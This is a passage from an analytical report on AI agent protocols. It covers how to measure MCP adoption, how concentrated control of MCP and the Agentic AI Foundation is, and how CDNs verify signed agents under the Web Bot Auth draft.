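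The last two rows correspond roughly to the figures that Anthropic and the Model Context Protocol Blog published on the same day. The ceiling under one is nearly twice the ceiling under the other. Neither result is a forecast. The apparent slowdown may not be real, because the July and November figures cover different SDKs.

The ceiling, K, can also rise. If assistants start handling hotel bookings for millions of people who have never used one, a curve fitted to developers' downloads will be far too low. Downloads might also level off because users switch to remote servers, which would look like decline even though use was still growing. Stein fitted exponential curves, which have no ceiling. They suit the period up to February 2026 but can't show when growth will end.

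An analyst should report the whole range of adoption ceilings that fit the data about equally well. If that range has no upper limit, growth hasn't measurably slowed, and the analyst shouldn't use the curve to decide when to act.

### Developers who go around MCP

All the counts so far could rise even while MCP lost share to alternatives. For example, an agent that can run commands on a computer can use a service's command-line tool without an MCP server.

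From 1 February 2027, agents that use Gmail, Drive and Google's other office services must connect through Google's MCP servers or its command-line tool, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Ordinary applications can keep using the older programming interfaces. Gerke adds in *Google zieht die Zügel an* that agents which stay on those interfaces will be held to free-tier quotas. Google says over 99 per cent of active developers are currently within its free quotas, so this limit may force few of them to move soon.

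The rule strengthens MCP by making it part of a very large platform's terms, but it also guarantees developers an alternative. Both routes require the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email, so this safeguard applies whichever becomes standard.

A growing number of skill files could now reflect MCP's success as easily as its decline. Skill files are written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. They looked like another rival to MCP because they can teach an agent to do a job with tools it already has. But as of 24 November 2026, MCP servers can deliver skills to Claude, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026).

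Browsers also make download counts harder to interpret. An agent that can operate a web browser can book a room on a hotel's site even if the hotel has no MCP server, but agents often get their browser through MCP, for example from Microsoft's Playwright server. In Stein's data, general-purpose tools such as browsers made up 14 per cent of tools and 45 per cent of downloads. Each of these downloads counts as MCP adoption, even though it lets the agent do without thousands of more specialised MCP servers.

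In late 2025, Zuplo (2026), which sells API management software, surveyed people building with MCP. It found that 72 per cent expected to use MCP more over the next year, but only 54 per cent were confident that it would persist or become an industry standard. The sample came partly from Zuplo's own network and consisted of people who already knew MCP well, so developers in general were probably less confident. The survey also found that 58 per cent were wrapping existing APIs, which should make it easier to leave MCP because the original API remains. Zuplo also named Code Mode, in which an agent writes a short program to call many tools at once, as part of a possible long-term challenge to MCP.

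IBM released the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, a month before Google released A2A for much the same purpose. ACP's developers merged their work into A2A later that year. Official backing isn't enough to save a protocol. In the 1980s, the European Community, national telephone administrations and IBM all endorsed OSI, the main competitor to TCP/IP. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, by the early 1990s, many of the committees designing OSI were coordinating their work by email that ran on TCP/IP. A count of messages would have favoured TCP/IP even though OSI had the stronger endorsements.

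### A live contest or a settled one

| What to count | Live contest | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| New services for agents | Many launch without an MCP server | Nearly all launch with one, and few offer anything else |
| Agents' calls | MCP's share shifts noticeably from quarter to quarter | MCP's share stays high while the total grows |
| Client applications | Vendors keep adding other routes | Vendors drop other routes |
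| Reaction to disruption | Developers leave after a breaking change or a new fee | Developers complain and stay |

MCP's July 2026 release broke existing software, but downloads still rose from 400–500 million to over 700 million by late November. This is some evidence that developers preferred migrating to leaving, although many could have stayed on an older version.

MCP appears to have won against other tool protocols, since even Anthropic's largest competitors support it, but it is still competing with command-line tools. Google will soon have unusually good data on this competition, because it offers both and requires outside agents to identify themselves as agents. It recommends the command-line tool mainly for agents on local machines and MCP for those in the cloud, so the useful comparison is among agents that could use either. If nearly all of those agents choose MCP, and keep choosing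 it after Google starts charging for heavier use in April 2027, MCP has probably won against command-line tools too.

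## Concentration: who controls the specifications and the main implementations

If MCP wins, who can change it will matter a lot. A few companies run the assistants, cloud services and registries through which most people use MCP, and their market shares show how much of that use they could move at once. A smaller group of people decides what goes into the specification. These two kinds of concentration need separate measurements, because a company could handle half of all MCP calls without having a vote on the protocol.

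### Market shares

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Eight firms with 12.5 per cent each give 8 × 156.25 = 1,250. Four firms with 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent give 2,500 + 625 + 225 + 100 = 3,450. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same score, which is eight in the first market and about 2.9 in the second. The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

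An analyst could calculate the index for at least three parts of the MCP market:

- clients: each assistant's share of MCP calls
- hosting: each cloud provider's share of the calls that remote servers receive
- registries: each registry's share of the searches that developers and agents make for servers

Public data don't support any of these calculations yet. Claude's monthly calls are public, but for ChatGPT only the growth in calls is. In December 2025, Anthropic named AWS, Cloudflare, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as hosting providers but didn't give their shares. The official registry's share would be hard to interpret even if somebody measured it, because other sites copy its listings.

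AgentMarketIndex's install count is the nearest thing to usable data. Ten listings had about 64 million of the 99 million installs. If those ten were equal, the HHI across listings would be about 420, but if one of them had nearly all of the 64 million, it would be almost 4,200. The install count therefore leaves the HHI uncertain by a factor of ten. A regulator could get a much better estimate by asking the main assistant companies to share their monthly call counts in confidence.

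Market shares can also miss concentration in shared code. Thousands of companies write MCP servers, so an HHI of server developers would be low, but many of these companies build on the same official SDKs, and a weakness in the SDKs can affect every server built on them. Bucknall and colleagues describe an April 2026 report by the security company OX Security that these SDKs pass a launch command from a client's settings to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the settings may be able to run any program on the machine.

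### Who can change MCP

Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the project's first formal governance rules in July 2025. Anyone can submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal, but only a few people can approve one. As of early December 2026, the rules name two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers. These eight meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Either lead can veto any decision, and the leads appoint and remove the other core maintainers.

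Both leads come from Anthropic, where David Soria Parra co-created MCP and Den Delimarsky works on it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, every member of the group works for one of eight companies.

Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* describes lead maintainer as a role held for life, with no path of promotion into it. In practice, Justin Spahr-Summers, MCP's other inventor, is now an emeritus lead maintainer, and three former core maintainers also have emeritus status. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Delimarsky was moving up from core maintainer to lead, and that Clare Liguori of AWS was joining the core group. The existing leaders choose the new members, and the wider community has no way to remove anyone.

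Control over changes to the governance rules is even tighter. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, which then needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers (six out of eight) and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. The two leads can also replace core maintainers who vote against them. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that any decision to make the leadership more accountable rests with these two people, which is slightly too strong because an amendment also needs the core maintainers' votes.

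The project gives seats to individuals rather than companies, partly to prevent capture by any single organisation. This helps somewhat, because a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat and the old employer can't send a replacement. But an employer still has influence over a maintainer who works on MCP full-time. An analyst should therefore record each maintainer's employer and update the record when people move, as Delimarsky did from Microsoft to Anthropic.

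### Seats at the foundation

AAIF, MCP's home since December 2025, sells membership in tiers. The table combines the fees that the Agentic AI Foundation listed in October 2026 with the seats that Bucknall and colleagues found in its charters:

| Tier | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Governing Board | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
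| Gold | $200,000 | One seat for the whole tier | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
| Associate (approved non-profit, academic and government bodies) | Free | None | None |

The charter allows no more than eight platinum members. AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held these places since the launch, and in October the fee page still marked the tier as unavailable. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) counted 247 AAIF members in August, including Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo as new gold members. The 239 members below platinum have only one board seat among them, which belongs to the gold tier and which Shopify held in July.

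The HHI understates concentration when applied to these seats. Eight equal votes on the Technical Committee score 1,250, the same as the market of eight equal firms, and nine on the full board score about 1,111. The index counts only those with a share, so it leaves out the 239 members with no vote on the committee. It also gives a veto the same weight as a vote.

The most unusual part of AAIF's charter is a veto held by some of its members. Bucknall and colleagues report that during a three-year "startup period", any platinum member that contributed a project can block charter amendments, new rules or policies, an increase in the platinum cap, and the admission of further projects. They identify these members as Anthropic, which contributed MCP; Block, which contributed the agent program goose; and OpenAI, which contributed AGENTS.md.

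Some people also hold positions in several of these bodies. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the Technical Committee, and an MCP core maintainer is its co-chair. A third person, apparently Nick Cooper of OpenAI, is a core maintainer and sits on both the committee and the board. Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists Cooper as a board member and MCP core maintainer. This overlap helps the bodies coordinate, but someone who loses an argument in one body will face some of the same people in another.

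AAIF's board controls the budget and outreach and reviews new projects, but MCP's maintainers decide technical questions, including what goes into the specification. When Anthropic donated the protocol, it said MCP's governance model would remain unchanged. A hotel chain that wanted a field for proof of delegation would therefore need to persuade the maintainers, and even a platinum membership wouldn't give it a vote on the proposal.

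### A2A moves in

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and on 17 August 2026 the protocol moved from the foundation's general portfolio into AAIF. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) suggests that putting it alongside MCP could make it easier for companies to switch between AI providers. AAIF now hosts both the main protocol for tools and the main protocol for communication between agents, which gives its eight platinum members a say in setting both.

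The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's 150 or more partner organisations, some of them direct competitors, would cooperate only if none of them controlled the protocol. The same announcement shows that A2A's users extend well beyond the companies with the most seats. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way. Neither company is among the eight platinum members, all of which are American.

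Since AAIF was still in its startup period, Anthropic, Block or OpenAI could apparently have vetoed A2A's admission. They let it in, and also admitted agentgateway in June and Agent Router in September. This is mild evidence that they aren't using their vetoes to keep competitors out. A2A complements MCP, though, so whether they would admit a rival protocol for tools is a harder test.

It is unclear whether the move gave Google a veto. Google is a platinum member and created A2A, but it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation before AAIF took it in. Bucknall and colleagues, writing in October, still name only the original three companies.

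### Other ways to run a standard

AAIF's structure is unusually closed even for the Linux Foundation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software for running applications in the cloud, gives its gold members one board seat for every five members and its silver members one for every ten, up to three seats for each tier. The PyTorch Foundation, home of a widely used machine-learning library, gives gold members one seat for every three and uses CNCF's rule for silver. In February 2026, AAIF announced 18 new gold and 79 new silver members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Those newcomers alone would have qualified for six board seats under CNCF's formula and nine under PyTorch's, whereas at AAIF the gold members among them got a share in one seat.

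CNCF also has a separate technical board for "end users", companies that run the software but don't sell it. This is perhaps the most useful model for agent protocols, because hotels and employers are in much the same position and have to live with whatever the protocol leaves out. CNCF's charter names neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. Bucknall and colleagues found no such statement in AAIF's charter, and no policy on conflicts of interest.

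The technical projects differ in similar ways:

| Project or body | How its leaders get their positions | How they can lose them |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Existing leaders choose them | They leave, or a lead maintainer removes a core maintainer |
| PyTorch | A lead maintainer has final authority, as at MCP | A supermajority of core maintainers can remove the lead |
| Kubernetes (a CNCF project) | Active contributors elect a seven-member committee | Their two-year terms end |
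| IETF | A randomly drawn committee appoints them | Most terms end after two years, and a recall is possible |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) goes furthest in spreading control. It has no members, so anyone can join a working group, and the group's chairs judge when it has reached rough consensus. Each year the IETF draws ten volunteers at random from regular participants, for example people who have attended three of the last five meetings. These ten appoint most of the organisation's leaders. If twenty eligible participants sign a petition, a second randomly drawn committee can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

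Random selection makes it hard for a company to guarantee its own people top positions, but many companies still pay staff to do the IETF's work. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32 to 42 per cent of the IETF's drafts from 2010 to 2019. They also cite complaints that the IETF's confrontational working style drives away non-profit groups. They present the IETF as evidence that accountable leadership is possible, but don't claim that MCP should copy it.

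### Does the concentration matter?

A small leadership may be better at security because it can impose an unpopular fix, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that this is plausible. MCP's maintainers can push through a disruptive change when they want one, as they did with the July 2026 release, which Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls a break with the earlier standard. They did not want one in the OX Security case, where a proposed fix would have restricted clients to launching verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the client's settings are trustworthy, so application developers have to guard them. That position is defensible because the fix would have disrupted every existing server that runs on the user's own machine, but outsiders who disagreed had nowhere to appeal.

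The startup period is the only part of these arrangements with an end date; the platinum cap and the lifetime roles are open-ended. Defenders could also say that tight control suits a fast-growing project and will loosen later, but for now that loosening is only a hope.

MCP's licence lets unhappy users copy the code and specification and start a rival, but the rival would lack the assistants and servers that make MCP useful. Many of the companies that could back it already support MCP through AAIF. A threat to leave would carry weight from Google or Microsoft but almost none from a hotel chain. Many people who have never contributed to MCP also have a stake in how it works, such as an employee whose assistant books the wrong week.

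The case for neutral hosting is stronger. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, write that AAIF was meant to keep agents from splitting into incompatible vendor systems. OpenAI said no single company would control the direction of AGENTS.md. Since donating MCP, Anthropic can no longer rewrite the protocol's governance rules without the Linux Foundation's agreement. The donation has also made some of the work easier to follow and join. The Technical Committee records its meetings and lets anyone observe them, and AAIF has set up working groups on subjects including identity and trust. Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* shows that Cisco and Shopify, neither of them a platinum member, have chaired groups. But observers and working-group chairs can only recommend changes to MCP, and either lead maintainer can still refuse them.

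### Few people to persuade, and few ways to reach them

A small leadership can make a late change easier because fewer people have to consent. If each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, a change that needs everyone's consent passes 81 per cent of the time with two people and 43 per cent with eight.

AAIF's biggest members could also put such a change into use quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make major assistants, and Google, Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare host MCP servers. If these six companies agreed on a format for proof of delegation, it could reach the specification, the SDKs, the assistants and the cloud services within a release or two. Thousands of smaller companies would get it through software they already use. A government could also negotiate with or regulate six companies far more easily than thousands.

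But a feature that the two decision-makers dislike is much less likely to pass. If each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the change passes 1 per cent of the time. People with the same employer are unlikely to decide independently, so one person's decision may settle the matter either way. A group that lost at the IETF could hope for different leaders in two years, but at MCP it would have to wait for someone to leave and then hope that the remaining leaders chose a more sympathetic successor. Proof of delegation might need such a change of leaders, because operators have little reason of their own to support it.

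A regulator that relies on a few companies to make a change quickly also relies on them to say what is feasible. That is a good reason to keep independent engineers involved well before any rule is needed.

### Dates and records to watch

AAIF's startup period ends in about December 2028, counting from its launch. If the eight platinum members then keep the cap and leave silver members without a seat, the argument that tight control was temporary will look weak. Raising the cap earlier would be a good sign, because every veto holder would have to allow it.

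Four MCP releases are due before the end of 2028, and any of them could settle how agents identify themselves and prove their delegation. AAIF could therefore open up after the most important design choices have been made. The first useful date is 30 March 2027, when an analyst can check whether the release includes anything on agent identity and who wrote that part.

MCP's rules require maintainers to record decisions and the supporting discussions on a shared Discord server. An analyst could use these records to count vetoes and calculate the share of accepted proposals whose authors came from outside the eight platinum companies, much like the research on who writes the IETF's drafts. A falling share would suggest that those companies were tightening their control while the text of the specification was still changing.

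## Signed agents: how content delivery networks verify automated visitors

A content delivery network (CDN) can decide by itself how to treat agents that visit its customers' websites, whereas any change to MCP needs approval from the protocol's maintainers. Cloudflare and Akamai, two large CDNs, already check agents' signatures under Web Bot Auth, although the standard is still a draft.

Without signatures, a website has to identify a bot mostly by its internet address and its user-agent string, a line of text the visiting program sends to identify itself. According to minutes from the IETF (2025), Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare said at the effort's founding session in July 2025 that anyone can claim any user-agent string.

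### One signed request

In the Lisbon booking, the travel firm's reservation agent opens the hotel's website to read the cancellation terms. Before the agent can sign anything, the firm creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The firm can safely publish the public key because that key can only check signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, reserves a fixed path on the firm's domain for a file of public keys, called a key directory.

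The agent's request could then look like this, with invented names and times:

| Part of the request | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Page and site | The cancellation terms at `hotel.example` | Says what the agent wants |
| `Signature-Agent` | `reservations.example` | Gives the address of the key directory |
| `Signature-Input`: signed parts | The site's name and the `Signature-Agent` line | Lists what the signature covers |
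| `Signature-Input`: `created` and `expires` | 10:00 and 10:01 | Limits how long the signature is valid |
| `Signature-Input`: `keyid` | A fingerprint computed from the public key | Shows which key to use |
| `Signature-Input`: `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | Separates this signature from other kinds |
| `Signature` | A long string of characters | The signature itself |

The hotel's CDN checks the request in four steps:

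1. It reads the address in `Signature-Agent` and fetches the key directory, unless it has a recent copy.
2. It finds the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid`.
3. It uses that key to check the signature against the parts of the request that the agent listed.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

A request is verified if everything matches and invalid if the signature is wrong or out of date. If the CDN can't get the key, perhaps because the travel firm's server is down, the request is unverified. Meunier and Major advise CDNs to keep unverified requests separate from invalid ones.

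The hotel could also do all this without a CDN. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a way for websites to set terms for agents, describes a prototype that checks signatures and does three related jobs in about 550 lines of code.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the listed parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent's intentions are good, or whether anyone authorised the request.

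The list of signed parts can be very short. The agent in the example signed only the site's name and its own address, which is all the draft requires. Until 10:01, anyone who manages to copy the request could reuse its signature for any other page on the hotel's site, including the booking form. The travel firm can prevent this by having the agent also sign the page's address and the type of request.

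To protect the contents of a form, the agent must also compute and sign a digest, a short code that changes if the contents change. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. It would matter a lot in the Lisbon dispute, since a booking form usually sends its dates in the part of the request that only a digest protects. With a signed digest, the hotel could show which week the reservation agent asked for. The current draft already lets operators sign digests, so an analyst could track how many do so for bookings and purchases.

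The signature is also weak evidence of who the operator is. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles the travel firm's and sign every request correctly. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them on later visits.

Sometimes the key belongs to a platform that runs agents for many customers. According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), Amazon's cloud service for agents, Bedrock AgentCore, signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service. Amazon plans to give each customer a separate key. Until then, a hotel can tell that an agent runs on Amazon's service, but not which customer is responsible for it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so the visitor may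 not even be an AI agent.

The draft does not cover delegation. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the request. The website can see that both took part, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the charter of the group responsible for the standard, also excludes authentication of the agent's user. It limits the work to websites meant mainly for people, so the assistant's MCP calls and A2A messages are out of scope too.

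No standards group is therefore clearly responsible for a proof-of-delegation format. *terms.txt* suggests raising the issue with the Web Bot Auth group, although the group's charter doesn't cover it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) describes a closely related problem, which is that agents act for millions of people but websites see only the intermediaries. Cloudflare proposed a collaborative approach to it. If a large CDN deploys a delegation format before the IETF starts work on one, the IETF may again have to standardise something that is already in use.

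### A stolen key

Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a key. If a thief steals the travel firm's private key, the firm can delete the matching public key from its directory, but it has no channel for warning CDNs, so each CDN will accept the key until its copy of the directory expires. The draft's sample directory lets CDNs keep a copy for 24 hours. If the firm deletes the key at noon, a CDN that fetched the directory at 11:59 could accept the thief's signatures until 11:59 the next day.

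Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only remedy that acts faster. Short lifetimes limit the reuse of copied requests, but a thief who has the private key can make new signatures. Letting CDNs cache public keys for only an hour would help more, but could require up to 24 times as many fetches.

Another drawback of deleting a key is that it stops every agent that signs with it, including those working for other customers. In the Lisbon example, the key belongs to the travel firm, so the employer can't delete it to stop one agent.

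### A product before a standard

Cloudflare began using signatures well before the IETF had a group to standardise them. The dates come from Rijo, the IETF's records and *WG Action* (2025) by the IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Cloudflare publishes its proposal |
| 1 July 2025 | Cloudflare starts accepting signatures in its Verified Bots programme |
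| 28 August 2025 | Cloudflare adds a "signed agents" category for automation that users direct |
| 23 October 2025 | The IETF forms the Web Bot Auth working group |
| April 2026 | Deadline for sending the IESG the main specifications |
| August 2026 | Deadline for sending the IESG the operational guidance |
| 1 September 2026 | The working group adopts Meunier and Major's draft |

The document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) confirms the adoption date. Adoption means the working group has taken over the text from its two authors, who work for Cloudflare and Google. It doesn't mean the IETF has approved it. On 2 September, more than four months after the April deadline, the group had not sent the draft to the IESG. The September version appears to be the latest, and it will expire on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it or moves it forward.

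The working group's draft replaced an earlier individual draft, which is still on the IETF's website, labeled "expired & archived". Someone who finds only that page might conclude that the project had been abandoned. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* dates the group's charter to early 2026, several months too late.

The design was still changing after more than a year of use. In August 2026, Meunier and Major changed what identifies an agent from the key itself to the address that publishes it, so websites can still recognize an agent after its operator replaces its keys. They also dealt with a problem Jonathan Hoyland had raised at a meeting in November 2025, that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own address. CDNs must now record each key together with the address where they found it. These are basic changes, so the specification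 was evidently still open to redesign that summer, though some operators still send an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header.

### Who signs and who checks

| Company | Role | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Checks | Operators must register a key directory before Cloudflare counts their traffic as verified |
| Akamai | Checks | Each customer chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block verified bots |
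| Google | Signs | Signs some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages for users |
| OpenAI | Signs | ChatGPT agent signs its requests |
| Amazon | Signs | Bedrock AgentCore signs browser traffic with a shared key |

Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes the company's own system, and the other entries come from Rijo and Search Engine Journal. Rijo adds that Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have released support for the protocol, and that Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on it.

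Google is the most cautious of these companies. It calls its signing experimental and advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and related checks to identify its agents. This is good evidence against lock-in for now, because a website that follows the advice could stop checking signatures and still recognise Google's agents.

*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) used a method that can show how many websites CDNs serve, which a count of CDNs doesn't. It took a list of a million popular domains from February 2026, looked up the internet addresses behind each one, and matched those addresses to infrastructure providers. It found addresses for 893,411 domains.

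Repeat measurements need to use the same denominator to be comparable. A CDN with 200,000 of the domains would have 20 per cent of the full list but 22 per cent of the domains that have addresses. They also need to count domains instead of addresses. The domains in the study had about 1.6 addresses each, so counting addresses would exaggerate the share of any CDN that gives each site several.

Even a correct share measures only a CDN's reach. A hotel can use a CDN for speed without paying for its bot controls, or pay for them and set them to admit everyone. Because visits are concentrated on popular sites, an analyst should also report shares of traffic if the CDNs will provide them.

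### Measuring how far signing has spread

The share of agents' requests that carry a valid signature is the natural measure of adoption, but the total number of agent requests is hard to count because many unsigned agents use ordinary browsers and look much like people. Suppose a CDN recognises 100 million agent requests in a month, of which 40 million have valid signatures. The share appears to be 40 per cent, but if the CDN mistook another 100 million agent requests for human ones, the real share is 20 per cent.

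A narrower measure, the share of one operator's agent requests that are signed, is more reliable. Google publishes ways to recognise its agents by internet address, so a CDN can count Google-Agent's unsigned requests as well as its signed ones. The same method would work for other operators that publish their addresses. The CDN should leave out search and training crawlers, because a few busy crawlers could easily make more requests than thousands of agents.

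If the standard is spreading beyond Cloudflare, the number of independent verifiers should rise. A verifier should count as independent only if it fetches the keys and decides for itself whom to trust, because ten CDNs that all copied one company's approved list would be relying on that company's decisions.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which an operator states its identity, its purpose, how many requests to expect and its keys. Whoever maintains a shared registry could list many such operators without judging them, and each CDN would still fetch the keys itself. But operators write their own cards, so a CDN that wants to know whether a card is true has to check it or trust somebody else's check.

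Default settings may have more influence than either count. A hotel with no security team will probably leave its CDN's settings alone, so the CDN in effect sets the hotel's policy. An analyst should keep a dated record of each CDN's defaults for signed agents, for unsigned bots that name themselves, and for unsigned visitors that only look automated. The record should list defaults for new customers separately. If a CDN starts blocking unsigned agents on new accounts, the change will affect few websites at first, which makes it a useful leading indicator.

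### How websites treat unsigned visitors

The most important indicator is how websites treat unsigned agents, because this determines whether an operator can realistically decline to sign. If most websites turn unsigned agents away, operators have to sign, and they have to use a method that the largest CDNs accept.

Meunier and Major write that a verifier can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, including whether it is automated, human or evasive, and that their protocol gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. However, Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* warns that bot-management products, which sort bots into "good" or "verified" and "bad" or "unverified", may put some good agents in the bad group if they lack proper authentication. Akamai's other detection methods have to flag an agent first, so a missing signature alone doesn't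 put it in the same group as scrapers and fraudsters. Akamai also says the categories need more nuance.

The meaning of a missing signature also changes as signing spreads. Suppose 100 automated visitors come to a hotel's site, 60 of them honest and 40 abusive. The hotel gains 1 from each honest visitor and loses 1 from each abusive one, and only honest operators sign:

| Honest visitors that sign | Unsigned automated visitors | Abusive share of these | Hotel's gain from admitting them |
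|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% | 20 |
| 30 | 70 | 57% | −10 |
| 54 | 46 | 87% | −34 |

At first the hotel does best to admit unsigned bots. Once half the honest operators sign, it does better to block all unsigned bots, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. Blocking pressures the remaining honest operators to sign, which makes blocking more attractive still. Meunier and Major's statement is therefore a fair description of a web where few agents sign, but it becomes less accurate as more do.

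If 900 human visitors also arrive without signatures, only about 4 per cent of all unsigned visitors in the last row are abusive, so blocking everyone unsigned would mostly shut out visitors who aren't abusive. The hotel has to separate bots from people first, and it shuts out a potential guest whenever it mistakes a person for a bot. That could change if browsers start to supply credentials for human visitors. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that Cloudflare was developing a protocol with browser makers to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents. If most browsers adopted it, a visitor with no credential would stand out much more.

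Outsiders can measure how websites treat unsigned visitors without help from the CDNs. A researcher could send the same harmless request to 1,000 websites in several versions, all from the same internet address, and count how many sites return the page. The results below are invented:

| Version of the request | Sites that return the page |
|---|---|
| Signed by an operator on the CDN's approved list | 950 |
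| Signed by a new operator with a valid key | 700 |
| Unsigned | 650 |

In this example, a valid signature alone gives an agent access to 50 more sites, and a place on the CDN's approved list gives it access to another 250, so the CDN's approval adds five times as much access as the signature. If the new operator had reached 930 sites instead, the signature would account for nearly all of the added access. The researcher should repeat the test every few months and report the results for each CDN separately.

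The test should also record prices. At the IETF's November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer group whose bot checks the prices that an anonymous person would see. A hotel that recognises the bot could let it in but show it a different price.

Researchers can also count how often websites refuse unsigned requests and ask for a signature, which the draft allows. These replies contain a standard header called `Accept-Signature`. If they go from rare to common, unsigned agents are losing access, whatever the standard was intended to do.

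### Are CDNs becoming gatekeepers?

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, approves of signatures but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To be listed as a verified bot or signed agent, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes operators whose traffic drops off and relists them when it returns. Nemethi accepts that this keeps the list reliable for paying customers, but argues that it lets Cloudflare decide which agents other people trust. A charity that checks hotel prices once a month could struggle to stay on such a list, even if it behaves well.

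Many engineers had similar worries when the working group met in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Gillmor warned that the scheme might provide a "fast lane for well-resourced providers" while the contest between bots and bot detectors continued for everyone else. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour, and said large companies would be fine but small, independent ones might not. Eric Rescorla defended anonymous browsing. The objections were so fundamental that the chairs dropped the detailed proposals from the agenda. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter, which was less than two weeks old.

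Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, who co-wrote the draft, responded that supporters of signing also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. The draft requires no existing relationship between an operator and a website, so in principle a new company can publish a key and start signing requests the same day. Buying a dedicated block of internet addresses, an older way to make a bot recognisable, is slow and expensive. John Levine compared the problem to email spam, where reputation systems have improved over three decades but are still imperfect.

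In *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), Cloudflare promises site owners tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. Cloudflare's *봇과 인간의 비교를 넘어서기* (roughly, "Moving past bots versus humans") argues that websites should care about a visitor's intent and behaviour, because some bots are welcome and some people aren't. It describes signatures as a way for crawlers to identify themselves voluntarily.

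These replies are persuasive about the protocol but less so about Cloudflare's programme. The protocol needs no prior relationship, but Cloudflare adds one by requiring operators to register. A website owner can overrule Cloudflare's list, but a small hotel has little idea which of a thousand operators deserve access and will usually accept the CDN's judgement. Nottingham, who works for Cloudflare, acknowledged in November 2025 that bots could become more centralised as reputations build up.

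Cloudflare now also judges how verified bots behave. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) announced a system that continuously evaluates whether they respect websites' preferences, including requests to slow down. This improves on TRUSTe's privacy seals, which often went unchecked. It also gives Cloudflare more power over operators, and the IETF can't set rules for it, because the working group's charter excludes tracking or assigning reputations. An operator that loses its verified status has to persuade Cloudflare to restore it, so it would be worth recording whether Cloudflare publishes its criteria and offers an appeal, as well as what its default settings are.

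In the working group's charter, the IETF tells the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address effects on the openness of the web in its operational guidance. That guidance was due in August 2026, but in early September the group's page still listed no document for it. CDNs are therefore setting their defaults without the advice that was supposed to protect smaller operators.

### An anonymous alternative

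Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that limits what bots can do without revealing which bot is which. It works like this:

1. The travel firm registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether operators meet a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a $100 payment.
2. The anchor gives the firm an endorsement.
3. When the reservation agent first visits the hotel's site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid endorsement without revealing whose. The proof includes a code that exposes any attempt to use the same endorsement there twice in one period.
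4. The site gives the agent an anonymous credential that is good for a limited number of requests.

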